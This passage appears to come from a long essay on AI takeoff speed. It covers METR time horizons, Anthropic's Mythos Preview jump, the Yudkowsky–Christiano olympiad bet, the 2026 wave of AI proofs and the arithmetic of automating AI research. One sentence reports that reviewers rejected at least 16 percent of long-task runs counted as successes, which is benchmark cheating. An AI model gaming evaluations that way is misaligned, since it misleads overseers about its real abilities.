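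Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen a reasonable case that a great expansion of reinforcement learning could produce a model with an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 instead reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

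Other forecasters then underestimated progress. In January 2026 a METR researcher predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours when it came out the following month. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast pace will be temporary, because reinforcement learning will eventually take up a sizable share of the computing budget, and companies will then be unable to multiply their spending on it many times over in a couple of years.

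The time horizon cannot show whether Mythos Preview was a jump, because METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR added this warning in May, when it added an early version of the model. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting one statistical error lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Cheating also affects the results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes.

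### Claude Mythos Preview

The main evidence for a jump comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's best models had followed a nearly straight line for years, and Mythos Preview scored above that line.

Anthropic gave exact figures when it released Claude Opus 4.7. The line through Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, Mythos Preview came 0.43 years, or about five months, early. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the line, or a little less than a month early.

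The system card also describes the change as a ratio of slopes. Anthropic picked an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one line before it and another after it, and divided the second slope by the first. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

The ratios differ so much because they spread the same gain over different lengths of time. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 only two months before. A single gain of 5.8 points on top of a trend of 13.6 points a year raises the slope to about 29 points a year over four and a half months, or 2.1 times the trend. Over two months the slope is about 48, or 3.6 times the trend, and over a full year it is about 19, or 1.4 times. A breakpoint close enough to the jump can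 make the ratio as large as one likes. The figure of 4.28 describes one model's lead over its predecessor and is a poor guide to how fast later models would improve. The five-month lead is more informative because it doesn't depend on a breakpoint, though it does depend on the fitted trend.

Even the 5.8 points are uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for the model. In the index's formula, with a set to 1, raising a model's ability by one unit increases its success rate from 50 to 73 percent on a question that matches its ability, but only from 98 to 99 percent on a question four units below it. Easy tests therefore leave a wide range of possible index scores. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty and wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

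In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd weighed four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make long tasks suddenly easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic may have made progress earlier than it otherwise would have, and it could not repeat such an increase every two months. Anthropic itself attributed the improvement to human research.

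The result for Opus 4.7 fits the explanation based on size. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi took the model's return to the old trend line as confirmation that Mythos Preview was ahead because Anthropic had learned to make use of a larger model. The result is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because the two models were announced close together.

A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* used a different measure and called the model "a huge discontinuous jump". It solved 93.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6. The commenter converted these scores into time horizons and got an increase of 5.7 times in 61 days. At METR's usual pace at the time, one doubling every 4.3 months, that increase would have taken about 11 months, so even this estimate puts the model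 only about nine months ahead of schedule. The conversion is shaky, as the commenter acknowledged, because nobody knows the highest score actually achievable on the test.

### Whether other companies' models remove the jump

Anthropic's line includes only Anthropic's models. The writer Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and added models from other companies. According to Zvi's summary in *Claude Mythos #3*, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on this scale, and Mythos Preview put Anthropic narrowly ahead. The model broke Anthropic's trend but not the whole field's. Greenblatt disputed that the comparison was meaningful. One difficulty is that the index Naam converted from shares only a few tests and models with the public one.

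Zvi thought the comparison meaningful but still preferred to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Whatever made those models score poorly on the public index probably affects Mythos Preview too, so catching up on that index would be a real change. His preference is reasonable if the question is whether Anthropic found a better way to build models. But the takeoff debate is more about how suddenly the world's most capable AI improves and whether one project leaves the rest behind. The trend for the whole field matters more for that debate, and Naam's figures show no jump in it.

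In hacking, by contrast, Mythos Preview was ahead of every company's models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The advance was clearest in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known weakness. The evidence was weaker for finding weaknesses. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

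Scott Alexander argued that even the hacking ability had grown continuously, since scores on one security benchmark had risen from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. He also repeated an argument from the debate over emergent abilities, that a strict test can make steady progress look sudden. Zvi replied that the tasks that matter are sometimes those above a certain level of difficulty. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step of one simulated network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A seven-month lead can therefore have large practical effects without being a large discontinuity.

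### Whether longer reasoning slows takeoff

Reasoning models have also given gradualists a new argument. The forum post *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* takes its name from "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It assumes that performance depends on both the compute used in training and the compute used at run time, when the model answers:

performance = log(training compute) + log(run-time compute)

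Under this formula, using 100 times as much compute at run time helps as much as using 100 times as much in training. A developer could find out its next model's abilities by running the current one for much longer on each problem. Dangerous abilities would first appear in a slow, expensive form, in a model that had already passed its safety tests, rather than all at once at the end of a training run.

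If this worked perfectly, it would give more warning than any method for predicting emergent abilities. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a factor of 100 in compute would give a little over three years of warning. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of six each year, the warning would be about 17 months.

One commenter objected that no amount of thinking time would let GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, pass a hard mathematics competition. The post's author answered that nobody had trained GPT-2 to reason. That is fair, but it means the exchange works only between models with similar training. Another commenter argued that a person who cannot solve a problem in 20 years is unlikely to solve it in 40, even if somebody more capable needs only a month. Models may likewise reach a point where more thinking no longer helps. Someone replied that returns to thinking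 are logarithmic, so the fair comparison is between 100 months and 10,000, a length of time no human has tried.

A more serious objection concerns new methods. If a company, or its AI, finds a design that uses training compute 100 times as efficiently, then by the same formula the gain equals that from 100 times the compute, and it arrives all at once. The formula describes how performance improves with existing methods and doesn't limit what a better method could add. One commenter accepted much of the argument but still expected self-improvement, once it began, to take months rather than years. Other readers pointed out that a new way to improve AI is likely to bring powerful systems closer, even if it makes progress smoother.

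Mythos Preview provides a rough test. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for hard-to-find information, it scored 86.9 percent to Opus 4.6's 83.7 percent. Zvi notes that Opus 4.6 used 4.9 times as many tokens, each at a fifth of the price, so the two cost about the same. On this benchmark, a smaller model using more tokens nearly matched the larger one. But Mythos Preview often wrote exploits that let an attacker run any program, which earlier models rarely did, and early warning matters most for dangerous abilities like this one.

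The arrival of reasoning models does not fit the argument well either. Giving older models more time to reason would not have shown what the new training could do, and Epoch AI's study found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. Longer reasoning may make progress smoother between changes of method, but it may do little to smooth the jumps that occur when the method changes.

### The trends in late 2026

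The speed-up at Anthropic lasted beyond one model. METR spent August to October 2026 reviewing the company's internal data. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A single gain the size of Mythos Preview's lead, spread over a year, would give a ratio of about 1.4. The higher measured ratio suggests that later models kept up a faster pace and did not all return to the old trend line as Opus 4.7 had.

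The evidence is inconclusive, because other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It warned that Anthropic's relatively slow earlier progress might have inflated the estimate, which is a version of Naam's point. It also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which counts against extending Todd's explanation for Mythos Preview to the whole year. How much AI's own research contributed is a separate, disputed question.

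In METR's broader update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. Some of the new tasks are much longer, and others have no simple right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

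*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, but on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither they nor four other models met the standard it expects of an employee. These results support the caution in the April study, because the steep trends come mainly from work that a computer can check.

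### A bend, a step or a steady exponential

People describe these trends as a steady exponential, an upward bend or a step, partly because they start their graphs at different dates. METR's time horizon looks like a steady exponential with a short doubling time if the graph starts in 2024, but the same recent models form an upward bend if it starts in 2019. Mythos Preview looks like a step compared with earlier Claude models alone, but like ordinary progress once OpenAI's models are included.

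A speedup of this size fits the gradualist view. As Christiano had expected, companies adopted the improvement quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and its competitors were building their own within months. Reasoning models also still use the Transformer, though developers train it differently. That favors Christiano in the 2021 disagreement about whether better language models would need a new architecture, although reinforcement learning on this scale is a bigger change to training than he had described. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he expected some trends to break upward without warning, and that few people had forecast that the pace would double or triple.

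Defenders of the discontinuity view mostly deny that these years test it. The participant who offered to bet 2:1 against Christiano's central predictions wrote that sudden progress was supposed to begin once AI could do AI research and improve itself. That person was mildly surprised that progress had been smooth so far, but knew of nobody who had made strong predictions about this stage.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had said how large a sharp break would have to be to count in Yudkowsky's favor, and Yudkowsky declined to describe the years before the final rise. The only jump they tried to measure together was the one in Go, which they put at about ten years, roughly 24 times Mythos Preview's lead.

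Ten years is a demanding threshold for a field that moves this fast, however. If METR's horizon doubles every 131 days, ten years of progress means about 28 doublings. That would take the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to more than a million years of human work, so a jump that large would itself be the takeoff. A more useful comparison is the roughly three years that the move to full automation takes in Davidson's model. A three-year jump at that stage would skip the whole transition, and even a one-year jump would remove much of the time to prepare. Mythos Preview's five months would cover about a seventh of the transition.

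## The olympiad bet and the mathematics that followed

Yudkowsky and Christiano found only one near-term event on which their forecasts clearly differed, which was whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this more than 16 percent and Christiano less than 8. Two AI models reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. By their own probabilities, the result favors him by a factor of two. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. That was a much bigger event, but it is harder to score because neither man had given a probability for it.

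### The terms of the bet

The IMO is a yearly contest for high school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours each day, and have to write complete proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. A gold medal usually requires solving five problems, but in some years four are enough.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI solved a series of theorem-proving problems in 2023 and won the olympiad in 2024. He suspected that the field lacked one key idea, as computer Go had before AlphaGo. Christiano first put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1 percent, then put the chance of a win by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent. He agreed that theorem proving had received little money and that many easy improvements remained, but he did not think they would be enough to win the olympiad within four years.

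Yudkowsky doubted that anyone can reliably rule out an AI achievement more than about two years ahead. He had once asked a gathering of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, and AI did it the year after the two years ran out.

Christiano then went through ten past contests. He thought an impressive theorem prover would probably fail in four, might just win gold in another four, and could plausibly win in the remaining two. He had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold, and an AI that entered every year would need only one easy contest. He regretted his 4 percent and thought he deserved to lose some credit for it whatever happened. He raised his figure for gold to 8 percent and kept 4 percent for a stricter question, whether an AI would solve the hardest problem of any contest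 from 2022 to 2025. He normally counted problem 6 as the hardest. He used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. An existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, also required the AI to be open source, but he and Yudkowsky dropped that condition. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his estimate of "at least 16 percent" and otherwise treated it as exactly 16.

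At the time, one reader, a juror at a similar Romanian contest, thought gold was much easier for a machine than Christiano's two figures implied, because software could already solve most geometry problems mechanically. On a paper like the one from 2015, a specialized program might score 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Another reader thought most deep learning researchers would have given gold more than a 16 percent chance. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the unusual opinion.

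### From silver to gold

Google DeepMind came close in 2024. Its specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver medal standard. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the systems then took days rather than hours. For one problem that asked for an unknown number, AlphaProof generated several hundred guesses, eliminated most of them with simple counterexamples, and tried to prove the rest. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Christiano had said beforehand that a bronze or silver medal would not change his mind about anything.

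General language models were still far behind. When the US olympiad took place in March 2025, no model did well at first, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an experimental version of its Gemini model, had solved one of the harder problems from that contest. But traders in the market on the bet at Manifold, a prediction site, lowered the chance of gold from 82 percent in May to 45 percent on 12 July, three days before the international olympiad.

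Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems in ordinary language within the time limits but not the sixth. The cutoff for gold was 35, and 67 of the 630 human contestants reached it. IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model with very little training specific to the contest.

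The Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders had argued about whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone, because the AI had to exist before the problems did. The price rose to 93 percent after OpenAI's announcement. The market later resolved as yes, and a commenter on the original post said that Christiano confirmed the result.

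Dropping the open-source condition turned out to matter. A separate market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, counted only wins certified by the IMO Grand Challenge or a similar prize. Traders ended up paying a tenth of a cent for a share worth a dollar if an AI won. Yudkowsky had predicted that a rule of this kind could cause the forecast to be judged wrong even if the ability existed.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem. Problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted under his rule, and no AI solved it. His credit for this can't be measured, because Yudkowsky never gave a figure of his own.

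### What the result is worth

Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold above 16 percent and Christiano had put it below 8, so the likelihood ratio for gold is at least 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. A factor of two is one bit, which is what Christiano had promised Yudkowsky ("1 bit of epistemic credit") if Yudkowsky won. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor, which is an eighth of a bit. If Christiano had kept his original estimate of 4 percent, the ratio for gold would have been 4 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, or two bits.

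Someone who gave Yudkowsky's view a 33 percent chance before the contest should now give it 50 percent, if the forecasts fairly represent the two views. A reader of the original post doubted that they do. Neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question, and the reader suggested an update of about 1.05 to 1, which would raise the same person's estimate from 33 to only 34 percent. Christiano largely agreed and moved his stronger claim about relative weights into a footnote.

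Many people expected an AI to win gold for reasons unrelated to a sudden takeoff. One commenter put the chance at 30 percent in 2022, and another bet on it at even odds in early 2023. If many gradualists would have put the chance at 16 percent or more, the gold result counts against Christiano's judgment about mathematics but hardly at all against gradualism.

A side question from the original exchange could also reduce Yudkowsky's lead. Christiano guessed that an AI that won gold would have only a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems, because he did not expect AI to jump straight past human level. He thought Yudkowsky might say 50 percent. The models solved five. With those figures, the result would favor Christiano by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1, and the combined ratio in Yudkowsky's favor would fall from 2 to 1.25. But Yudkowsky never agreed to the 50 percent, so the calculation shows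 how easily a one-bit lead can shrink but should not be counted as a second result.

### The case for Yudkowsky

Christiano himself made the best argument for giving the bet more weight. He wrote in advance that a gold medal would be significant evidence that engineering effort and social facts, rather than slow, smooth scaling, set the pace of takeoff. He said it might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet itself justifies. He also expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, doubling the odds.

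The result also supports what Yudkowsky had said about forecasting in general. The median forecast for the first AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would solve only 30 percent of MATH, a benchmark much easier than the IMO, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Christiano had claimed to have a good sense of which developments would be surprising, and he accepted beforehand that losing the bet would suggest his error bars were too narrow.

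### The case that it measures narrow progress

Christiano also listed what the bet could not test. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a jump there would be weak evidence about fields where many companies compete. There was almost no trend to extend, and the subject had little economic importance, so the bet did not test his forecast of heavy investment before takeoff either. He and Yudkowsky were even optimistic about similar methods. In 2021 he thought gold could come well before any massive economic impact and would be surprised only if it came within a few years, so their disagreement here was about dates. A commenter who returned to the bet after the result had lost track of the two men's underlying disagreement, and suggested that people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

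AI's progress to gold also looks fairly gradual. AI reached silver a year earlier, and several companies then reached gold at about the same time. Harmonic, a startup whose model writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems that summer. Contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, and METR soon estimated GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks at a little over two hours. By that measure, the models solved olympiad problems about when one would have expected.

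This is a good reply to anyone who calls the gold medal a discontinuity, but it relies on a trend that nobody had measured in 2021, so Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth curves that people find only afterward applies to it.

### How hard the 2025 problems were

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* argued that some results could generate hype without providing new information. Epoch concluded afterward that this had happened. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five that the models solved 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth 50. Only one earlier olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

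AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the problem rated 25 when testers gave it many attempts and let it choose among its own answers. The contest therefore placed AI ability somewhere between medium and brutal difficulty, which people already knew. Epoch AI thought the real advance was reliability, because the experimental models could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

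Epoch AI's argument is persuasive about what people learned in July 2025, but it has little bearing on the bet, which compares that month's result with forecasts from 2021. If the models could already do most of this in May, the evidence for Yudkowsky was available two months before the medal. The difficulty ratings matter more because they help show whether luck affected the result. Christiano had worried that an AI with several attempts would eventually get an easy exam, as happened in 2025. He might have won the bet if equally capable models had faced a harder exam.

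### The mathematics of 2026

After the medal, many mathematicians still doubted that olympiad skill would carry over to research, where one problem can take years. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had not really succeeded at problems that require creativity and could not do any task that takes a person six months.

That changed within half a year. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of the wave of AI results in mathematics to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counted such results as highly significant contributions that AI had made on its own. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem,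 a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

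On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and confirmed every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

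Few people had expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050 with AI's help. Forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

The best measure of the whole wave is djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

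### Whether the wave was a discontinuity

The wave was a jump by the standard that AI Impacts applies to other technologies. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 of the 100 problems in the previous 34 years, and the wave brought more progress in half a year. That put it more than 33 years ahead of the old trend, well above the group's ten-year threshold. The comparable figures are five months for Mythos Preview and about ten years for AlphaGo.

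However, the number of solved problems can jump even when ability rises smoothly. Open problems are ones nobody has solved, so an AI slightly weaker than the best mathematicians will solve almost none of them, while one slightly stronger may solve many. Suppose, for simplicity, that OpenAI's 4,000 problems were all equally difficult and that the model solved all 372. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a model two units weaker on the ability scale would have solved about 55, and one four units weaker only seven or eight, so each two-unit gain would multiply the count by about seven.

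This is the argument about strict scoring from the debate over emergent abilities, and it has the same limitation, because mathematicians care about theorems and for them the change was abrupt. It also does not show that ability rose smoothly. METR's time horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026. If it kept doubling every 4.3 months, it would have reached about 50 hours by November, roughly a week of human work. Problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades take far more work than that. Either AI progress in mathematics moved ahead of the general trend, or human working hours are a poor measure of how difficult these problems are for AI.

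### One month and sixteen months

Alexander had already used the Riemann hypothesis to define a hard takeoff in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay he wrote just after OpenAI's founding was announced. In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on January 1, and by February 1 it has proved the hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

He expected such speed because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of evolutionary work, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. If AI developers climbed this scale at a steady rate, they would spend a long time below the level of cows and then pass through the human range almost at once.

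In reality, models took 16 months to go from olympiad gold to the same proof. That understates the difference from Alexander's example, because the models of July 2025 were already far above the level of a cow and performed like some of the best high school mathematicians in the world. A fairer starting point might be 2023, when researchers were showing that leading models could not reliably multiply large numbers. Getting from there to the proof took more than three years, roughly forty times as long as in Alexander's example.

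In August 2025, a month after the gold medals, forum commenters argued about whether the old picture was already wrong. One thought it was too early to say. This commenter wrote that the best models could barely reason until late 2024, and that the picture would have aged well if they went from there to beyond human comprehension within a couple of years. Another, who had worked at MIRI, remembered taking Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity in days, weeks or months, which is much faster than a few years.

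Both points have become stronger since. AI has gone from school contests to the most famous open problem in mathematics about as quickly as the first commenter imagined. But it has done so publicly, in many steps, with rival companies close behind one another, and it has not overpowered anyone.

Alexander's example also treated the proof and the ring around the sun as parts of one event. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), too, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the hypothesis. But the proof came while the world economy was growing at about 3 percent a year. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he was sure that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

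### What each side can claim

Yudkowsky said almost immediately that the proof supported his side. Williams quotes him as calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", one that people had named in advance. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That enrichment is well beyond what most power reactors use but short of weapons grade, so he was claiming only that danger is near.

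He is right that the problem had a special place in these discussions. But in both older examples, the AI working on it can already rebuild the solar system. Neither Alexander nor Bostrom described a proof that would come before that point, as a warning. The proof shows that they either overestimated how much general power solving the problem would take or picked it only as a vivid example of a hard problem.

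Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If it is correct, an unaided human could prove the hypothesis in 2026, and Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than it first seemed. The other 31 problems on djbinder's list would still need explaining.

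The speed at which AI crossed the human range is a stronger argument for the discontinuity view. Alexander's argument implied that the gap between a talented student and the best specialists would be small, and in mathematics AI crossed it in less than a year and a half. Gradualists did not rule out such speed, but it fits less well with Christiano's expectation of a long period with mediocre systems. If AI crosses the human range equally fast in other fields, people will have little time to adapt to each new level.

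Gradualists can reply that weaker versions came first at every stage, as Christiano's general argument predicts. Anyone following mathematics had more than two years of warning between the silver medal and the Riemann proof. Gradualists can also point out that the wave has so far stayed within one field, where computers can check the answers. Williams considers a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. AI's weak results on real office work and tasks requiring judgment suggest that something like this was still true in November 2026.

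Nobody in the debate gave probabilities for how soon AI would move from olympiad problems to research mathematics, so neither side can turn these claims into a likelihood ratio. How much the results should change anyone's view depends mostly on whether skill at mathematics carries over to other work. Mathematics gives an AI no direct power over the world, but Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimization that makes AI models more capable. If the resemblance is close enough, AI research could speed up as mathematics did.

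## AI doing AI research: whether the decisive test has begun

Defenders of the discontinuity view expected a sudden change only once AI could do AI research, so they can answer every scorecard that favors gradualism by saying that smooth progress before then barely tests their view. By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of this research under human direction and had probably nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but no company had an AI that could do all of it alone. The stage at which the two views predict different things may have begun, but the measurements so far fit both.

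### The argument and the bet

The forum commenter who offered a 2:1 bet against Christiano made this argument "for the thousandth time" in an exchange from September 2024 or later, while admitting to mild surprise at how smooth progress had been. (The exchange mentions AlphaChip, the name that Google DeepMind gave its chip-design system that month.)

The bet was that Christiano's central predictions, including the output-doubling test, would turn out false. The commenter thought AI was unlikely to transform the economy before it became extremely powerful, because companies were scaling up their models much faster than the models were producing economic value. The commenter expected automated research to widen this gap, and would have been somewhat surprised to see world output double even once before growth became much faster. If the offer meant risking two dollars to win one, it makes sense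 only for someone who thinks the predictions have at least a two-thirds chance of failing. Christiano's own reported figure of 40 percent for a slow takeoff leaves 60 percent against it, which is close to two-thirds. World output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so nobody could have won the bet yet.

Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast already relied on recursive self-improvement, so the argument was not invented after the fact. But the earlier evidence still has some value, as the commenter's own surprise shows. Suppose the commenter would have given such smooth progress a 40 percent chance and a gradualist would have given it 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 2 to 1 for gradualism, as large as the ratio in Yudkowsky's favor from the olympiad bet. Anyone who sets aside the smooth years because AI was not yet improving itself should give equally little weight to the olympiad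 gold, which favored Yudkowsky.

Another participant replied that AI was already doing AI research, and pointed to AlphaChip, AI-written code and AI-generated training data. The commenter agreed that "a tiny bit" of this was happening, but thought that people had overstated AlphaChip's results and that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much research it does. The other participant could not imagine a threshold between AI automating 99.99 percent of someone's work and 100 percent, and guessed that the current figure was closer to 20 percent than 1 percent. The commenter accepted that it was a matter of degree.

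### How automation becomes speed

Whether there is a threshold depends on how much the remaining human work slows everything down. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days. The other 10 days are unchanged, so the project takes 19 days and the total speed-up is 100/19, or about 5.3. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the total speed-up is

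1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Making AI faster helps less and less when part of a project isn't automated. If AI did 90 percent of a 100-day project instantly, the rest would still take 10 days, so the project could be finished at most 10 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Total speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
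| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

If AI is ten times faster than people, the second participant is right, and automating the last few percent makes little difference. If AI is a thousand times faster, going from 99 to 100 percent automation makes research eleven times faster, though the step from 99.99 to 100 percent adds only a tenth. A company that automated its last 1 percent within a few months would then see something close to the jump that Yudkowsky expected, even though the share of automated work had risen smoothly.

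The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, they would do more of the tasks AI made easier, which would raise output somewhat, but the extra work would often be work that wasn't worth doing before.

Limited compute reduces the gain further, because experiments do not run faster when AI reasons faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that experiments and other training took the rest. In Tadepalli's formula, which combines research labor with compute, if all the labor becomes 5.3 times as productive but compute stays the same, progress becomes only 2.5 times as fast.

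Researchers disagree about how large the reduction is. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It interprets Anthropic's estimate to mean that people would have to work about 40 times as fast to double progress, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. Tadepalli's formula is much closer to Redwood Research's guess, since it predicts that progress would be 2.4 times as fast if labor were 5 times as fast, and 7.6 times as fast if labor were 40 times as fast.

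### When the loop sustains itself

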